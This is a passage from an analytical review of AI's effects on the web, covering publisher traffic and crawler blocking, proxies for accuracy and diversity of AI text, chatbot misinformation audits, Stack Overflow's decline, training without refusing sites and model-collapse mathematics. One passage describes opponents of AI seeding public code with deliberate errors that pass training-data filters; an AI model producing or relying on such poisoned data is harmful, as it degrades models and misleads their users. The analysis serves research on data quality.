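The estimated effect varies with a publisher's traffic. It is −0.069 for the 50 publishers with the most traffic in Semrush's data, −0.034 for those ranked 51 to 100, and 0.016 for those ranked 101 to 500. Even at a lenient threshold, only the estimate for the top 50 is statistically significant. Traffic data for smaller sites are less accurate, so the analysis could have missed a real effect on them. When the researchers followed publishers for longer, the estimates stayed negative but became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks.

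Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a publisher less often once it refuses them, so fewer people think of visiting it directly.

The timing of the fall is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because blocking crawlers can't remove a newspaper from a model that OpenAI has already trained. Within six weeks, blocking could only affect chatbots that look up pages as they answer, and these sent publishers very few visits before May 2024. The fall may be real, but it remains unexplained. Peyronnet cites the result as evidence that sites lose traffic when they block crawlers, but it supports that only for the largest publishers and the first few months.

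### Richer pages and steadier newsroom hiring

Zhao and Berman also used HTTP Archive's records to study what publishers put on their pages. They compared news publishers with the 100 largest retail sites before and after November 2022, so that general changes in web design would cancel out. Relative to the retailers, publishers' pages gained 68.1% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, and 50% more advertising and targeting components. Elements that mark articles and sections fell by 31.2%, though this result is weaker after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The number of new web addresses for text articles also declined moderately, while the number for images grew substantially.

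Zhao and Berman read this as a move towards content that language models can't easily copy. The evidence for that is mixed. Images, video and other media grew 40.8% more at the publishers than at the retailers, but the difference isn't statistically significant after the same correction. Buttons and forms can be part of an interactive graphic, but also of a subscription offer or a cookie notice. The results are more persuasive evidence that publishers didn't respond to cheap machine-written text by publishing much more text of their own.

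They found no sign that publishers cut newsroom jobs first. Publishers advertised fewer editorial jobs and fewer other jobs after November 2022, but the monthly number of editorial advertisements per publisher fell by about 7.6 less than the number for other jobs. Job advertisements don't record layoffs, so a publisher could have dismissed reporters while its share of editorial vacancies rose.

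## Has AI-written text made the web less accurate or less varied?

Nobody has good evidence that AI text has made the web less accurate, but the tests so far are too weak to rule it out. The evidence that new pages have become more alike and more cheerful is somewhat better. Researchers can't measure accuracy or variety directly across thousands of pages, so they use proxies, which are things they can count and expect to change with accuracy or variety. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common complaints about AI text this way. Other organisations repeatedly test chatbots' answers, count AI-run news sites and survey the public.

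### Six complaints and their proxies

For each of 33 months, Dolezal and colleagues calculated an AI score from the share of text that their detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted. They correlated this score with one measurement for each complaint. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong if the two measures were unrelated. They treated p-values below 0.05 as significant.

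| Complaint | Survey respondents who agree | Proxy | Correlation with AI score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and viewpoints are less diverse | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Falsehoods are more frequent | 75.1% | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing is sanitised and cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
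| Articles no longer link to sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Texts are longer but contain less | 60.7% | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Writing styles are becoming uniform | 83.0% | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

To measure diversity of ideas, the researchers used software that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared pairs of pages on a scale where 1 means the same meaning and 0 means no relation. The average similarity was 0.0701 for AI pages, 33% higher than the 0.0526 for other pages. Both numbers are close to zero because random pages are mostly about unrelated things.

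The effect on new pages as a whole is smaller than 33%, because most pairs include at least one human page. If AI wrote a share $s$ of the pages, the average similarity is

$$S = s^2 S_{AA} + (1-s)^2 S_{HH} + 2s(1-s)\,S_{AH},$$

where the three terms cover pairs of AI pages, pairs of human pages and mixed pairs. With $s = 0.35$, and mixed pairs as dissimilar as human ones, the average would be about 4% higher than with no AI pages. If the similarity of mixed pairs were halfway between the other two, it would be about 12% higher. The proxy also reflects subject matter more than opinion. Articles for and against the same tax would probably count as similar, so the result is weak evidence that the range of viewpoints has narrowed.

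The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from each page. They then recruited 50 people through Prolific, each of whom checked the claims from five articles. The checkers searched established sources and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The researchers told them to search for at least one or two minutes per claim, and the task took 41 minutes on average. About 20% of the assignments overlapped so that the researchers could measure agreement between checkers, but the paper gives neither the level of agreement nor the number of claims.

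Only refuted claims count as errors, so the measured error rate is probably too low. If a language model invents a detail about a small company, for example, a checker who doesn't know the company and has two minutes to search will probably find no source that contradicts it, and will choose "not enough evidence".

A sentiment classifier trained on tweets scored the first 500 characters of each page. AI pages had an average positive score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the others. If human pages stayed the same and AI pages came to make up 35% of the total, the average would rise from 0.34 to about 0.47. The change would be much smaller if the AI pages mainly replaced cheerful sales copy that people would otherwise have written. According to the survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), earlier studies consistently find AI text more neutral than human text but disagree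 on whether it is more positive.

The other three proxies are further from the complaints they stand for. The link count leaves out menus and footers but includes every other link on the page, so a link to another article on the same site counts as much as one to an outside source. For the complaint about long texts with little content, the researchers measured compression, since repetitive text compresses well, but they didn't test whether pages had become longer. The paper also defines the compression ratio in two opposite ways. A page that shrinks from 3,000 bytes to 1,500 has a ratio of 2 in the results section and 0.5 in the methods section. The correlation of −0.02 is close to zero under either definition, but a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret.

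The paper also describes the style test in two ways. The results section mentions numerical representations of writing style, while the methods section describes the three-character sequences that two texts share. If the second description is right, the test is poor at detecting a uniform voice. The word "delve" adds only three sequences ("del", "elv" and "lve") to the hundreds on any page, and two pages in the same bland style can share few sequences if their subjects differ.

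### How much the correlations prove

AI's share of new pages rose through most of the three-year period, so anything else that rose over that time would correlate with it. Companies may have published more sales pages, for example, or the Internet Archive may have started to find different kinds of site. Dolezal and colleagues correlated the monthly levels. Correlating month-to-month changes, or each month's departure from the trend, would remove the effect of a shared trend.

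Their p-values also treat the months as independent, although neighbouring months usually resemble each other. A common approximation for the number of independent months is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the correlations of each series with its own value a month earlier. If these were 0.9 for the AI score and 0.5 for the proxy, which are invented values, 33 months would contain about as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones. The p-values for similarity and sentiment would rise to about 0.11 and 0.05, and neither result would clearly pass the test.

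Testing six hypotheses is less of a problem. With six independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. A standard correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.008, and both significant results still pass. The published p-values fit about 36 months of data better than 33, but 33 months should give p-values of about 0.006 and 0.0007, which would also pass.

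The null results are weak evidence that AI text had no effect. Fifty people checking five articles each could cover at most 250 articles, or about 38 claims a month. Suppose that 10% of claims on human-written pages are wrong, 20% of claims on AI-written pages are wrong, and the share of AI-written pages rises steadily from 0 to 35%. The overall error rate would rise by only 3.5 points, while chance would typically move each month's measured rate by about 5 points in either direction. A study of this size would find a significant correlation less than one time in five.

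The result for style is also compatible with a real effect, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.54 and includes the 0.47 that the researchers found for similarity of meaning. These results therefore don't show that AI has made ideas more uniform but left style alone.

### What the public believes

Dolezal and colleagues also surveyed 853 people through Prolific, matched to US adults on age, sex and ethnicity. Each person saw only some of the statements, so each percentage comes from about 300 answers and has a margin of error of nearly six points. A majority agreed with each of the six complaints. The percentages for the complaint about falsehoods add up to 110% (75.1% agreed, 14.3% were neutral and 20.6% disagreed), so they can't all be right, but more than half agreed whichever figure is wrong.

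These beliefs may be compatible with the tests on pages. The statement about falsehoods is about whether people encounter them more often, and they may do so on social media, in fake images or in chatbot answers, none of which were in the sample of pages. But every statement describes something getting worse, and people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Answers also appear to depend on opinions about AI. Among respondents who took a side, 91.3% of those with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society agreed with the complaints, compared with 71.1% of the others. Agreement was 88.3% among infrequent users of AI and 76.2% among regular users.

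### False claims in chatbot answers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, repeatedly asks leading chatbots about false claims that are circulating in the news. In the June 2025 edition, Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, collected 330 responses from 11 chatbots. NewsGuard's results vary widely between editions:

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Either |
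|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| January 2026 | Over 28% | Not published | Not published |

In September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) announced that the chatbots' "average fail rate", the share of answers that repeated a false claim, had doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. A month earlier, NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had also counted missing answers as failures. By that definition, the fail rate fell from 49% to 35%, and the share of answers that corrected the claim rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots had stopped declining to answer, which produced both more corrections and more falsehoods.

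The doubling also depends on the choice of month. If the comparison had ended in July 2025 instead of August, the rise since August 2024 would have been only two points. Random variation between 330 answers can't explain the 15-point jump from July to August, but a change of questions could. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) uses ten false claims per edition. If some claims are much easier to recognise as false than others, a new set of ten can move the average by ten points or more without any change in the chatbots. The August 2025 edition also covered ten chatbots instead of 11.

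Reusing the same claims would cause a different problem, because companies correct the answers that testers show them. After the radio network NPR ran a similar test with NewsGuard in July 2026, Microsoft's search engine Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared, and Google said it had updated some responses. Repeating the same questions would then show an improvement that might not extend to others. One solution is to keep some questions secret and repeat only those.

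NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots' answers with what people would find in an ordinary search, which NewsGuard's monitor does not do. The testers wrote 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Half were neutral and half assumed the falsehood was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. NPR counted a search as failing if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

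On average, the chatbots corrected the false narrative about three quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the search results did. AI summaries above search results left it unchallenged more often than the links did. Google's summaries usually corrected it, while Bing's usually didn't. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many answers counted as failures still gave useful context. The first objection limits what the test can show about society, because the test measures how chatbots handle propaganda when someone asks about it, and nobody has measured how often people do.

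AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR. A false page with few human readers can therefore still do harm if a chatbot uses it to answer a question that no reliable page covers.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It licenses its data to AI companies and now runs its own news chatbot, which uses only sources it has rated as generally reliable. The chatbot expanded to five European countries in September 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*). NewsGuard now competes with the products it grades, though this doesn't make the audits wrong. Readers have to fill in a form to get the full reports, and the public page for the May 2026 edition gives no result.

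### Counting AI-run news sites

NewsGuard also counts news sites that publish AI text with little human involvement. The count began with 49 sites in April 2023. Analysts found them by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports 3,006 sites in 16 languages by March 2026.

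NewsGuard (2026) announced in March that it had changed its method and now finds sites with Pangram's detector, after which analysts remove false positives. Searching for telltale phrases mostly finds publishers careless enough to leave them in, while a detector also finds those who delete them. The announcement lists three criteria: substantial AI content, no clear disclosure, and a presentation that suggests human authors. Sadeghi and colleagues' page lists a fourth, strong evidence that the site lacks significant human oversight. Without that criterion, a site could count even if its editors carefully check its undisclosed AI articles.

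The reported growth rate probably reflects the new method too. NewsGuard says the total more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. At that pace, a full year would have added at least 3,600 sites, more than the entire list. Either new sites began to appear much faster in the last few months, or the detector is finding old ones that the analysts had missed. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports on a count of more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, which suggests that many are still missing from the list. NewsGuard's total is therefore a minimum that depends heavily on how thoroughly its analysts search.

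Neither count shows how many people read these sites. A better measure of public harm would weight each page by its visits:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i v_i e_i}{\sum_i v_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the number of visits to page $i$ and $e_i$ the share of its claims that are false. Take an invented web with 1,000 AI pages that each get ten visits and are wrong in 20% of their claims, plus one newspaper article with 990,000 visits that is wrong in 2%. The average page has an error rate of 20%, but the average visit has one of 2.2%. Dolezal and colleagues count every page equally, and Visokay and colleagues found that AI text is most common on the least central pages. A rise in errors among new pages could thus leave most readers unaffected.

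Some claims travel far beyond the site that published them. NewsGuard reports that the site CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large American social media accounts then spread it. NewsGuard also links 358 of the 3,006 sites it tracks to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. Counting visits to the original page would leave out most of the audience for such a story, so measuring harm also requires tracking claims from site to site.

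### Trust in news and use of AI for news

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys people in dozens of countries every year about whether they use AI for news and whether they believe it. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source. The growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* puts weekly use at 4% in the United Kingdom and 6% in the United States, with no increase in either.

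False answers from chatbots can't yet account for much of what most people believe about the news. But these figures cover only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, not AI summaries in search results. Most of the Pew Research Center's panel had already seen those summaries in 2025, and they did worse than chatbots in NPR's test.

About 37% of people trust most news most of the time, and 20% trust news from chatbots. Among chatbot users, 44% trust chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. High trust isn't evidence that the answers are accurate, since users can only object to errors they notice. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about half of US adults who get news from chatbots have seen information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third struggled to tell true claims from false ones. These figures measure suspicion and confusion, so they are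 weak evidence of how many falsehoods people accepted.

In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 countries, nearly half of the people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. They make up about 4% of everyone surveyed, since only 9% use chatbots for news. Chatbot users are also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify the news. But these are self-reports, and the clicks that publishers record may be much rarer.

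The yearly trend in trust will be hard to interpret because the share of people who use chatbots is changing. If that share grew from 10% to 30% while trust stayed at 44% among users and 17% among everyone else, overall trust would rise from about 20% to 25% without either group becoming more trusting. The survey also draws new people each year, so it can't show whether using a chatbot makes people trust it or whether trusting people are the first to try one. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they start using chatbots, and to test their knowledge of the news as well as ask whom they trust.

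## Is the supply of good training data shrinking?

The supply is shrinking in some places. Programmers now ask fewer than 1,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that long supplied AI developers with text about code, down from more than 100,000 when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other sources have lost much less, and some have lost nothing. In one widely used training dataset, dropping every site that refuses AI crawlers removes about 8% of the text. Small models trained without that text did as well on general knowledge as models trained on all of it, and slightly worse in medicine. AI-written text does limited damage to later models as long as developers keep their older data, but it can't replace new human writing.

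Three quantities determine how much human writing a developer can collect in a year. Let $H$ be the text that people publish, $a$ the share of it that crawlers may take, and $M$ the AI text that they collect at the same time. Crawlers then bring back $aH$ of human text, and AI text makes up a share

$$d = \frac{M}{aH + M}$$

of the collection. AI text leaves the amount of human text unchanged but makes it harder to pick out. Refusals can increase the AI share even if nobody writes differently. Suppose that people publish 100 units of text and machines 33, so that $d$ is 25%. If the owners of 20 human units then refuse crawlers, $d$ rises to 29%.

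### How much people still write in public

Stack Overflow's owner lets anyone query its database, so it has one of the best public records of how much people write. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
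| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 969 questions on Stack Overflow for September 2026, compared with 109,120 for November 2022. The database used for these counts leaves out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions, so the real decline is probably steeper.

Monthly figures also change between queries. PPC Land counted 1,442 questions for July 2026, and Cornelißen's later query found 1,175. Deletions could explain that drop, but the count for June rose from 1,076 to 1,705, so either one report contains an error or the site restored some questions. These differences are far too small to affect the long-term trend.

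The site was shrinking before ChatGPT. Annual questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that pace, people would have asked about 817,000 questions in 2025, but they asked 109,000, or 87% fewer. This gap is a rough estimate of AI's effect because it includes anything else that changed after 2022. Some programmers blame moderators who close questions quickly and treat beginners harshly, but those complaints are much older than ChatGPT, and the site still received over 1.3 million questions in 2022. The decline may also reinforce itself, because programmers have less reason to ask when fewer people are there to answer.

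Studies of the first months after ChatGPT's release found much smaller effects. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, list two estimates for Stack Overflow, a 25% fall relative to other websites and an average fall of 14%. They point out that a comparison with other websites attributes to ChatGPT the effects of anything that affected only Stack Overflow.

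Their own study compares 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts or procedures, such as r/legaladvice, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, which a chatbot can't easily replace. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release to the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts could have hidden a loss of human ones, but their share rose only two to three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. The share would have had to rise 5.1 points more to hide even the smallest decline that earlier studies had reported for Reddit.

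Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found false "effects" as large as the published ones. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18.3% after the launch, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year. A decline of that size could explain the early Stack Overflow estimates, but it can't explain the later collapse. At 18% a year, a community would take about three and a half years to halve, and Stack Overflow lost 99% of its questions.

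### Which questions disappeared

The change in the mix of questions is further evidence that AI caused much of the fall. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI classifier to sort 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The topics people had asked about most before 2022, which language models had therefore seen most, lost share to rarer ones. The researchers found no similar shift between 2019 and 2022.

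They conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes, but this is true only of each type's share of questions. If the Python shares apply to the whole site, advanced questions fell by about 85%, from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, and basic questions fell by 99%. Model developers therefore also lost most of the supply of hard questions, which models need more than easy ones.

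Researchers disagree about whether it was mainly newer or experienced users who left. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a study that found the decline concentrated among newer users while experienced ones stayed. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors over 17 months, in which users with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Both findings could be right if newcomers stopped asking questions first, leaving experts with fewer to answer, but neither source includes the numbers needed to check this.

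Stack Overflow's managers say that predictions of its death confuse "a change in how people access knowledge" with the knowledge disappearing. In the company's 2026 survey, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), 64% of developers said they visit less often for simple questions. The archive still has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, but it can't cover software that came out after people stopped writing there. Cornelißen notes that a question to a chatbot is private, so the next person with the same problem never finds the answer. He leaves open whether models can learn new tools from documentation and code alone.

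### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia's losses are far smaller. PPC Land reports that human visits to the site fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because crawler visits grew by more than human visits fell. The 8% figure depends on how well Wikipedia's staff can tell people from bots. If they count some crawlers as people, the real loss of readers is larger.

Part of the fall is probably due to AI. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's comparison of language editions implies that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5% in 2024. Search supplies only some of Wikipedia's traffic, so an effect of that size would explain well under 5 points of the 8-point fall. Google has since extended the summaries to more searches, so the effect may have grown.

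There is less evidence on editors, and it is mixed. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2025 study that found "bounded effects" of ChatGPT on contributions to Wikipedia, while Han and colleagues cite work that found declining participation there. Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, so losing readers doesn't directly cut their income, as it does a newspaper's. But new editors start out as readers, so a drop in readership could reduce editing years later.

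### Training without the sites that refuse

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how refusals affect models by training them with and without pages from sites that refuse AI crawlers. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational pages filtered from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt only at the time of the crawl, so the dataset still contains pages from sites that refused later. The researchers removed every site that refused at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens (word pieces). The sites that lost the most pages covered news, science and technology, and health.

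The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without the sites that had refused averaged 42.8%. That small advantage comes from one test, Winogrande, without which the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points. The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused, which cut another 4% of the tokens but barely changed the average.

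A separate test of factual knowledge did show losses. The model trained without the refusing sites was worse at questions based on tables and lists, and more easily misled by deliberately altered facts. To test particular subjects, the researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that didn't refuse. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with or without some pages from the refusing sites. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

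| Refused pages added back | Biomedical research | Public health and science claims | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 | 65.1 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 | 64.6 |
| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 | 65.1 |
| Maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 | 65.3 |

Only the medical pages clearly helped in their own subject, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. News pages didn't improve answers about the news. The medical gain is modest evidence of a subject-specific benefit, because maths and science pages also raised the score on health and science claims, by 1.1 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a model trained on far less text, adding medical pages slightly lowered the biomedical score.

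Republished copies may explain why removing so many publishers had so little effect. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared 50 consecutive words or word pieces with text from the New York Times website. These documents made up 0.354% of the full dataset and 0.267% of the filtered one, or about three quarters of the original share. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. Refusing to let AI developers use its text therefore protects a publisher less than its owner might expect, and developers lose less too.

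These experiments could easily have missed a real loss. The models got 32% right on MMLU, a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. It is hard to detect missing knowledge with a model that knows so little, and the researchers don't know whether the gap grows with model size. They also removed old pages from an existing collection. If publishers keep refusing, developers will also lose articles about future events and discoveries, which other pages in an old dataset can't replace.

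The same approach has already been used outside experiments, to train an open language model. *Apertus* (2025) removed the pages of any site that blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers, including pages collected before the site blocked them. The filter cut a larger share of tokens in English than in other languages. Measuring how much the removal hurt the model would require an otherwise identical model trained with those pages included.

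Refusals also affect some developers more than others. OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow in 2024, and Reddit earned $36 million from data licences in one quarter, according to PPC Land. Companies that can pay still get this text, and companies that run chatbots may also learn from questions that people used to ask in public. The loss therefore falls mainly on academic researchers, smaller developers and others who depend on open archives.

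### How model collapse works

Even text that crawlers may freely take can be poor training data if a language model wrote it. Model collapse occurs when models get worse as each generation is trained on the output of earlier ones. Early experiments, such as those Shumailov and colleagues published in 2023, replaced the training data in each generation with the previous model's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues asked what happens if developers also keep the old data.

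They answered it exactly for linear regression, a simple method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose that the true weights are $w^*$ and a researcher estimates them from $T$ examples with $d$ inputs each. Each example contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, so the first estimate $\hat w_1$ misses the truth by a random error $u_1$. The researcher then uses $\hat w_1$ to produce new answers for the same inputs, adds fresh noise, and fits a second model to the result. The new noise adds another error, $u_2$. If each generation's data replaces the last, then

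$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + u_n,$$

and the errors pile up. The expected squared error after $n$ generations is $nB$, where

$$B = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

is the error of the first model.

If the data accumulate, the researcher fits generation $n$ to all $n$ batches at once, which gives the average of the $n$ separate fits. The first $n-1$ batches on their own give $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the newest batch gives $\hat w_{n-1} + u_n$. The average is therefore

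$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + \hat w_{n-1} + u_n}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{u_n}{n}.$$

The new error now counts for only $1/n$, and its square for $1/n^2$. The total is

$$B\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,B \approx 1.64\,B,$$

so the error never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

The table compares this result with two other cases. In one, the researcher discards old data but generates a larger batch each time. In the other, every new batch comes from the real world. Each number is the error as a multiple of $B$.

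| Generation | Latest output only | Latest output only, in growing amounts | All data kept | All batches real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 | 0 |

Keeping the original data prevents collapse, but later models never become better than the first. If each generation added new real data instead of AI text, the error after ten generations would be about a fifteenth as large. When the web is full of AI text, developers mostly lose the improvement that new human text would have brought.

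Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Replacing earlier data with new model output made each generation of models worse, while accumulating the data left them as good or better. But the "real" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tested how AI text affects models first trained on AI text. In image models, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated.

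### Mixed data and filtering

Developers of large models do seem to accumulate data. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Later theory has therefore concentrated on mixtures of real and AI text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulating data produced a worse model than training on real data alone, as in the table. It also describes a method that avoids collapse by adding only the newest model's output to the original real data, if the AI share is small. According to research cited in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), adding new real data in every generation also prevents collapse. This makes the supply of new human text more important than the amount of AI text.

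Roughly a quarter of web pages with enough text to analyse now contain AI writing, so developers who want new human text have to filter. Filters that judge whole sites by their reputation will miss AI text by trusted authors. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, words typical of language models became more common in answers on the network's code-heavy sites. Among 9,573 people who had posted regularly both before and after the release, the increase was about 60% as large as the overall estimate, though it was statistically significant for only one of the measures. Some of the long-standing contributors whom a developer would trust most therefore appear to write with AI's help. Stack Overflow, which is part of the network, has banned AI-generated content since shortly after ChatGPT's release, but such rules are hard to enforce.

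Filters that judge the text itself can miss errors in its content. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested public filters on code that opponents of AI had generated with deliberate errors. Most of the faulty code passed, at nearly the same rate as genuine code, because the filters check a document's form and not whether its content is correct. Some output from the kind of tools these opponents use has reached Common Crawl, and at least one page has reached FineWeb, a released training dataset. The amounts found are tiny, and AI companies may use better filters than the public ones. But a filter that misses deliberate errors in code is unlikely to catch the errors in ordinary chatbot output.

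### Can lost traffic shrink the web?

Peyronnet's model, which the opening section introduced through each publisher's choice to stay open or refuse crawlers, connects lost visits to the amount of new text. It describes the crawlable web by its volume $N$, its average quality and the rate $\lambda$ at which its content loses value. Volume changes according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = n(e)\,N\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right) - \lambda(e)\,N.$$

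The first term is new content, which slows as the web approaches a maximum size $K$, and the second is old content going stale. Both depend on the extraction rate $e$, the share of a page's value that AI search engines keep. The renewal rate is

$$n(e) = \pi\, r\,(1-e)\,\mu(e),$$

where $r(1-e)$ is what search visits still pay per unit of quality, $\mu(e)$ is the combined quality of the publishers that stay open, and $\pi$ converts income into new content. Higher extraction cuts renewal twice, by lowering every open publisher's income and by driving the best publishers out. The shift to short-lived content that Peyronnet assumes also speeds up the loss of value:

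$$\lambda(e) = \lambda(0) + \delta e.$$

The main result is a threshold $e^*$ where renewal exactly matches decay. Below it, the web settles at a smaller size with lower average quality. At or above it, the volume falls towards zero. Peyronnet's worked example spreads publishers evenly over all quality levels and sets both $r$ and the maximum size $K$ to 1. A publisher that refuses crawlers earns 0.6 per unit of quality from other sources and pays a fixed cost of 0.3. The conversion factor $\pi$ is 1.2, and content loses value at a rate of $0.05 + 0.1e$. These numbers give the following long-run outcomes:

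| Extraction rate | Share of publishers still open | Volume, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.73 | 91% | 8% |
| 0.74 or more | Under 90% | 0 |

In this example, the web loses almost two thirds of its volume before any publisher refuses. Anyone tracking only robots.txt files would see no change until the web was close to the threshold.

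Peyronnet also shows how companies could push extraction that far. A search company that cares only about the quality of today's answers has no reason to stop before publishers start to leave. One that plans for the long run keeps its extraction rate below the threshold, at about 0.54 in the example. With several such companies, each gains from extracting more while the others share the damage. The rate rises to 0.62 with two companies and 0.69 with five, and approaches the threshold as more join. User satisfaction would not warn a regulator of the collapse, because users in the model always prefer more direct answers from the current web.

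Peyronnet chose the parameters for illustration, so the table doesn't forecast when the real web would collapse. The results depend most on the assumption that search income pays for all new content, and Stack Overflow is a counterexample. Its contributors earned nothing from search visits, and they stopped posting mainly because programmers could ask a chatbot. The model therefore leaves out the main cause of the largest documented loss of public writing.

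Evidence that lost income leads to less publishing is weak so far. Zhao and Berman found only a moderate decline in new text articles at news publishers and no sign that they cut newsroom hiring first. But most of their data predate the steepest losses of search traffic, and a publisher can draw on its savings for a while before it cuts staff.

The prediction that the best publishers leave first has more support. Refusals are far more common among the sites that supply the most training text than among other sites. They are also far more common among reliable news sites than among misinformation sites, and Lawenda notes that popularity alone doesn't explain this gap.

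But the timing doesn't fit the model. By the end of 2023, 48% of the top news sites in ten countries had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to another study that Lawenda cites. Google launched AI Overviews only in May 2024, so AI search can't have been taking much of their traffic. They probably objected to unpaid training, and blocking OpenAI's crawlers didn't affect their Google listings. In the model, a publisher that refuses gives up all of its income from search. Real publishers lose much less by refusing, as long as companies run separate crawlers for search and training, so refusals can spread well before lost traffic starts to shrink the web.

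## Which measurements have given early warning?
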